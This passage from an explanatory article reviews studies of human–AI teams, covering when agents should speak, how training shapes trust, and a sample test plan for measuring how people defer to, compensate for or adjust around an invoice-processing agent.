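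Several people thought the agent should earn permission to act unprompted. One team treated it like a new employee and gave it only low-risk tasks within the team's own chat. Permission also has to be clear to everyone. Private messages were supposed to be optional, but one person couldn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to them.

Interviews like these can show how an interruption goes wrong, but not how often. The researchers deliberately chose people with good and bad opinions of the agent, and they had no similar teams without it for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether it raised or lowered output. Some of the agent's developers co-wrote the study, but they didn't conduct the interviews or see the raw answers.

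People's opinion of a talkative agent can also differ from their opinion of the team. Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Out of sync*, followed 17 student teams through weekly discussions with an AI that decided for itself when to speak. In some teams it challenged quick agreement, and in the others it encouraged quiet members to contribute. Students rated the encouraging version less helpful in all four sessions analysed. Yet the teams that used it rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at the start, and higher by the end.

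The encouragement may have worked slowly, or students may have bonded over an agent that some called an "annoying cheerleader". Teams that found the agent less helpful tended to improve more (r = 0.64), which fits the second explanation. Students also rated the agent more helpful in sessions when it said more. A developer who relied on those ratings might make the agent more talkative without improving the team. The study didn't measure the quality of the teams' work, so it doesn't show which version was more useful.

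### What people can practise

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) studied 30 teams that flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. Each team had two participants and a supposed AI pilot, played by a person. Teams received one of three kinds of training before their missions. During the missions, the researchers staged failures of the pilot and the equipment.

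In coordination training, the pilot sent and requested important information earlier than usual during one practice mission. The researchers hoped the participants would pick up the habit, and measured whether they did with the anticipation ratio. This is the number of times people send information divided by the number of times they ask for it.

Teams with coordination training had higher ratios, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the pilot's failures. The earlier experiments with a synthetic pilot left open the possible explanation that one member's habits of sharing information can spread to the others, and these results support it.

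Another group practised with a pilot that showed its limitations, so that they would expect its mistakes but keep working with it. Their trust held up better over the missions than that of teams with ordinary training, but they performed no better. Steadier trust alone therefore doesn't show that training worked.

Written instructions and practice have different effects. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people searched a map for targets and weapons while an agent flew a second aircraft. Beforehand, a third read a six-page description of the agent, a third had a practice round with it, and the rest did neither. The agent's aircraft could withstand more damage, so it made sense to send it to identify the weapons.

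Both forms of preparation helped people discover this division of work sooner. But average scores were similar, at 1,287 with the description, 1,295 with practice and 1,275 with neither. With groups of 20 and scores this varied, the experiment could have missed a difference of about 100 points.

People who read the description often left all the dangerous work to the agent. This strategy usually earned about 1,300 points, but they couldn't get the bonus for finishing early because the agent alone couldn't identify every weapon in time. People who had practised were more willing to let the agent set its own priorities, but they reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a description with structured practice and time to experiment.

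Teammates can also swap roles during practice. *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (2019) describes an earlier experiment in which people and robots swapped roles on an assembly task. This gave the partners a more similar understanding of the work and raised people's trust in the robot. An agent that can do only one job can't swap roles, but its teammates can still try its job.

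### A test plan for one team

Suppose two people and an agent process invoices in half-hour test rounds. Each invoice takes four steps: entering the amount, matching it to an order, choosing a budget code and approving it. The invoices are copies of old ones with known answers, so mistakes do no harm, and each round has more invoices than the team can finish.

1. Each person and the agent work alone for four rounds.
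2. The two people work together for four rounds.
3. The agent joins them for eight rounds.
4. The people work without it for four rounds.
5. The agent returns for eight rounds, then leaves for four.

This takes each person 16 hours. Removing the agent twice helps to separate its effect from improvement through practice.

The solo rounds show what share of the work to expect from each member. If the people finish ten and eight invoices a round and the agent finishes 20, the agent's expected share is 20/38, or 53 per cent. If the team then completes 30 invoices, or 120 steps, and the agent does 78 of those steps, its contribution share is 78/120, or 65 per cent. The people do the other 42 steps, compared with 72 when they worked alone.

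To find out why the team did less, the tester plants five errors in the agent's work each round, after telling people that some items will be tests. If they catch 16 of the 20 errors in the first four rounds with the agent and 6 of 20 in the next four, they are probably deferring more. If they still catch 16 but choose all the budget codes and leave the other steps to the agent, they are adjusting. If they also change 30 entries that were already correct, they are compensating for mistakes the agent didn't make. Five errors in 78 steps is about 6 per cent, so the tester should plant fewer if the agent is normally more accurate.

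The tester also counts the messages between the two people, leaving out those to the agent.

| Measure | Deference | Compensation | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's contribution share | Rises across most steps | Stays level or falls as people redo its work | May stay level while people change steps |
| Corrections | People catch fewer planted errors | People change more entries, including correct ones | People still catch planted errors |
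| Messages between people | Fewer about decisions | More about the agent's mistakes | More while they divide the work, then fewer |
| Output without the agent | May stay below the earlier level if skills have faded | Returns quickly to the earlier level | Dips until people resume their old roles |

The team's total output can hide all of this, as it did in the kitchen experiment by McDonald and Gonzalez. One person may also defer while the other compensates, so the tester should record each person's results separately.

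The rounds without the agent are the hardest to interpret. If the two people finished 18 invoices a round before it joined, 14 in the first round after it left and 18 again by the fourth, they probably just needed time to return to their old roles. If they stay at 14, they may have lost skill or motivation. Repeating the solo rounds would show whether each person has become slower or the two now work together less well.

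The same schedule can test when the agent should speak. In half of the rounds with the agent, chosen at random, it stays silent. In the others, it sends a message only when it hands over an invoice it is unsure about. If people catch more errors in the rounds with messages without finishing fewer invoices, the messages are worth keeping.
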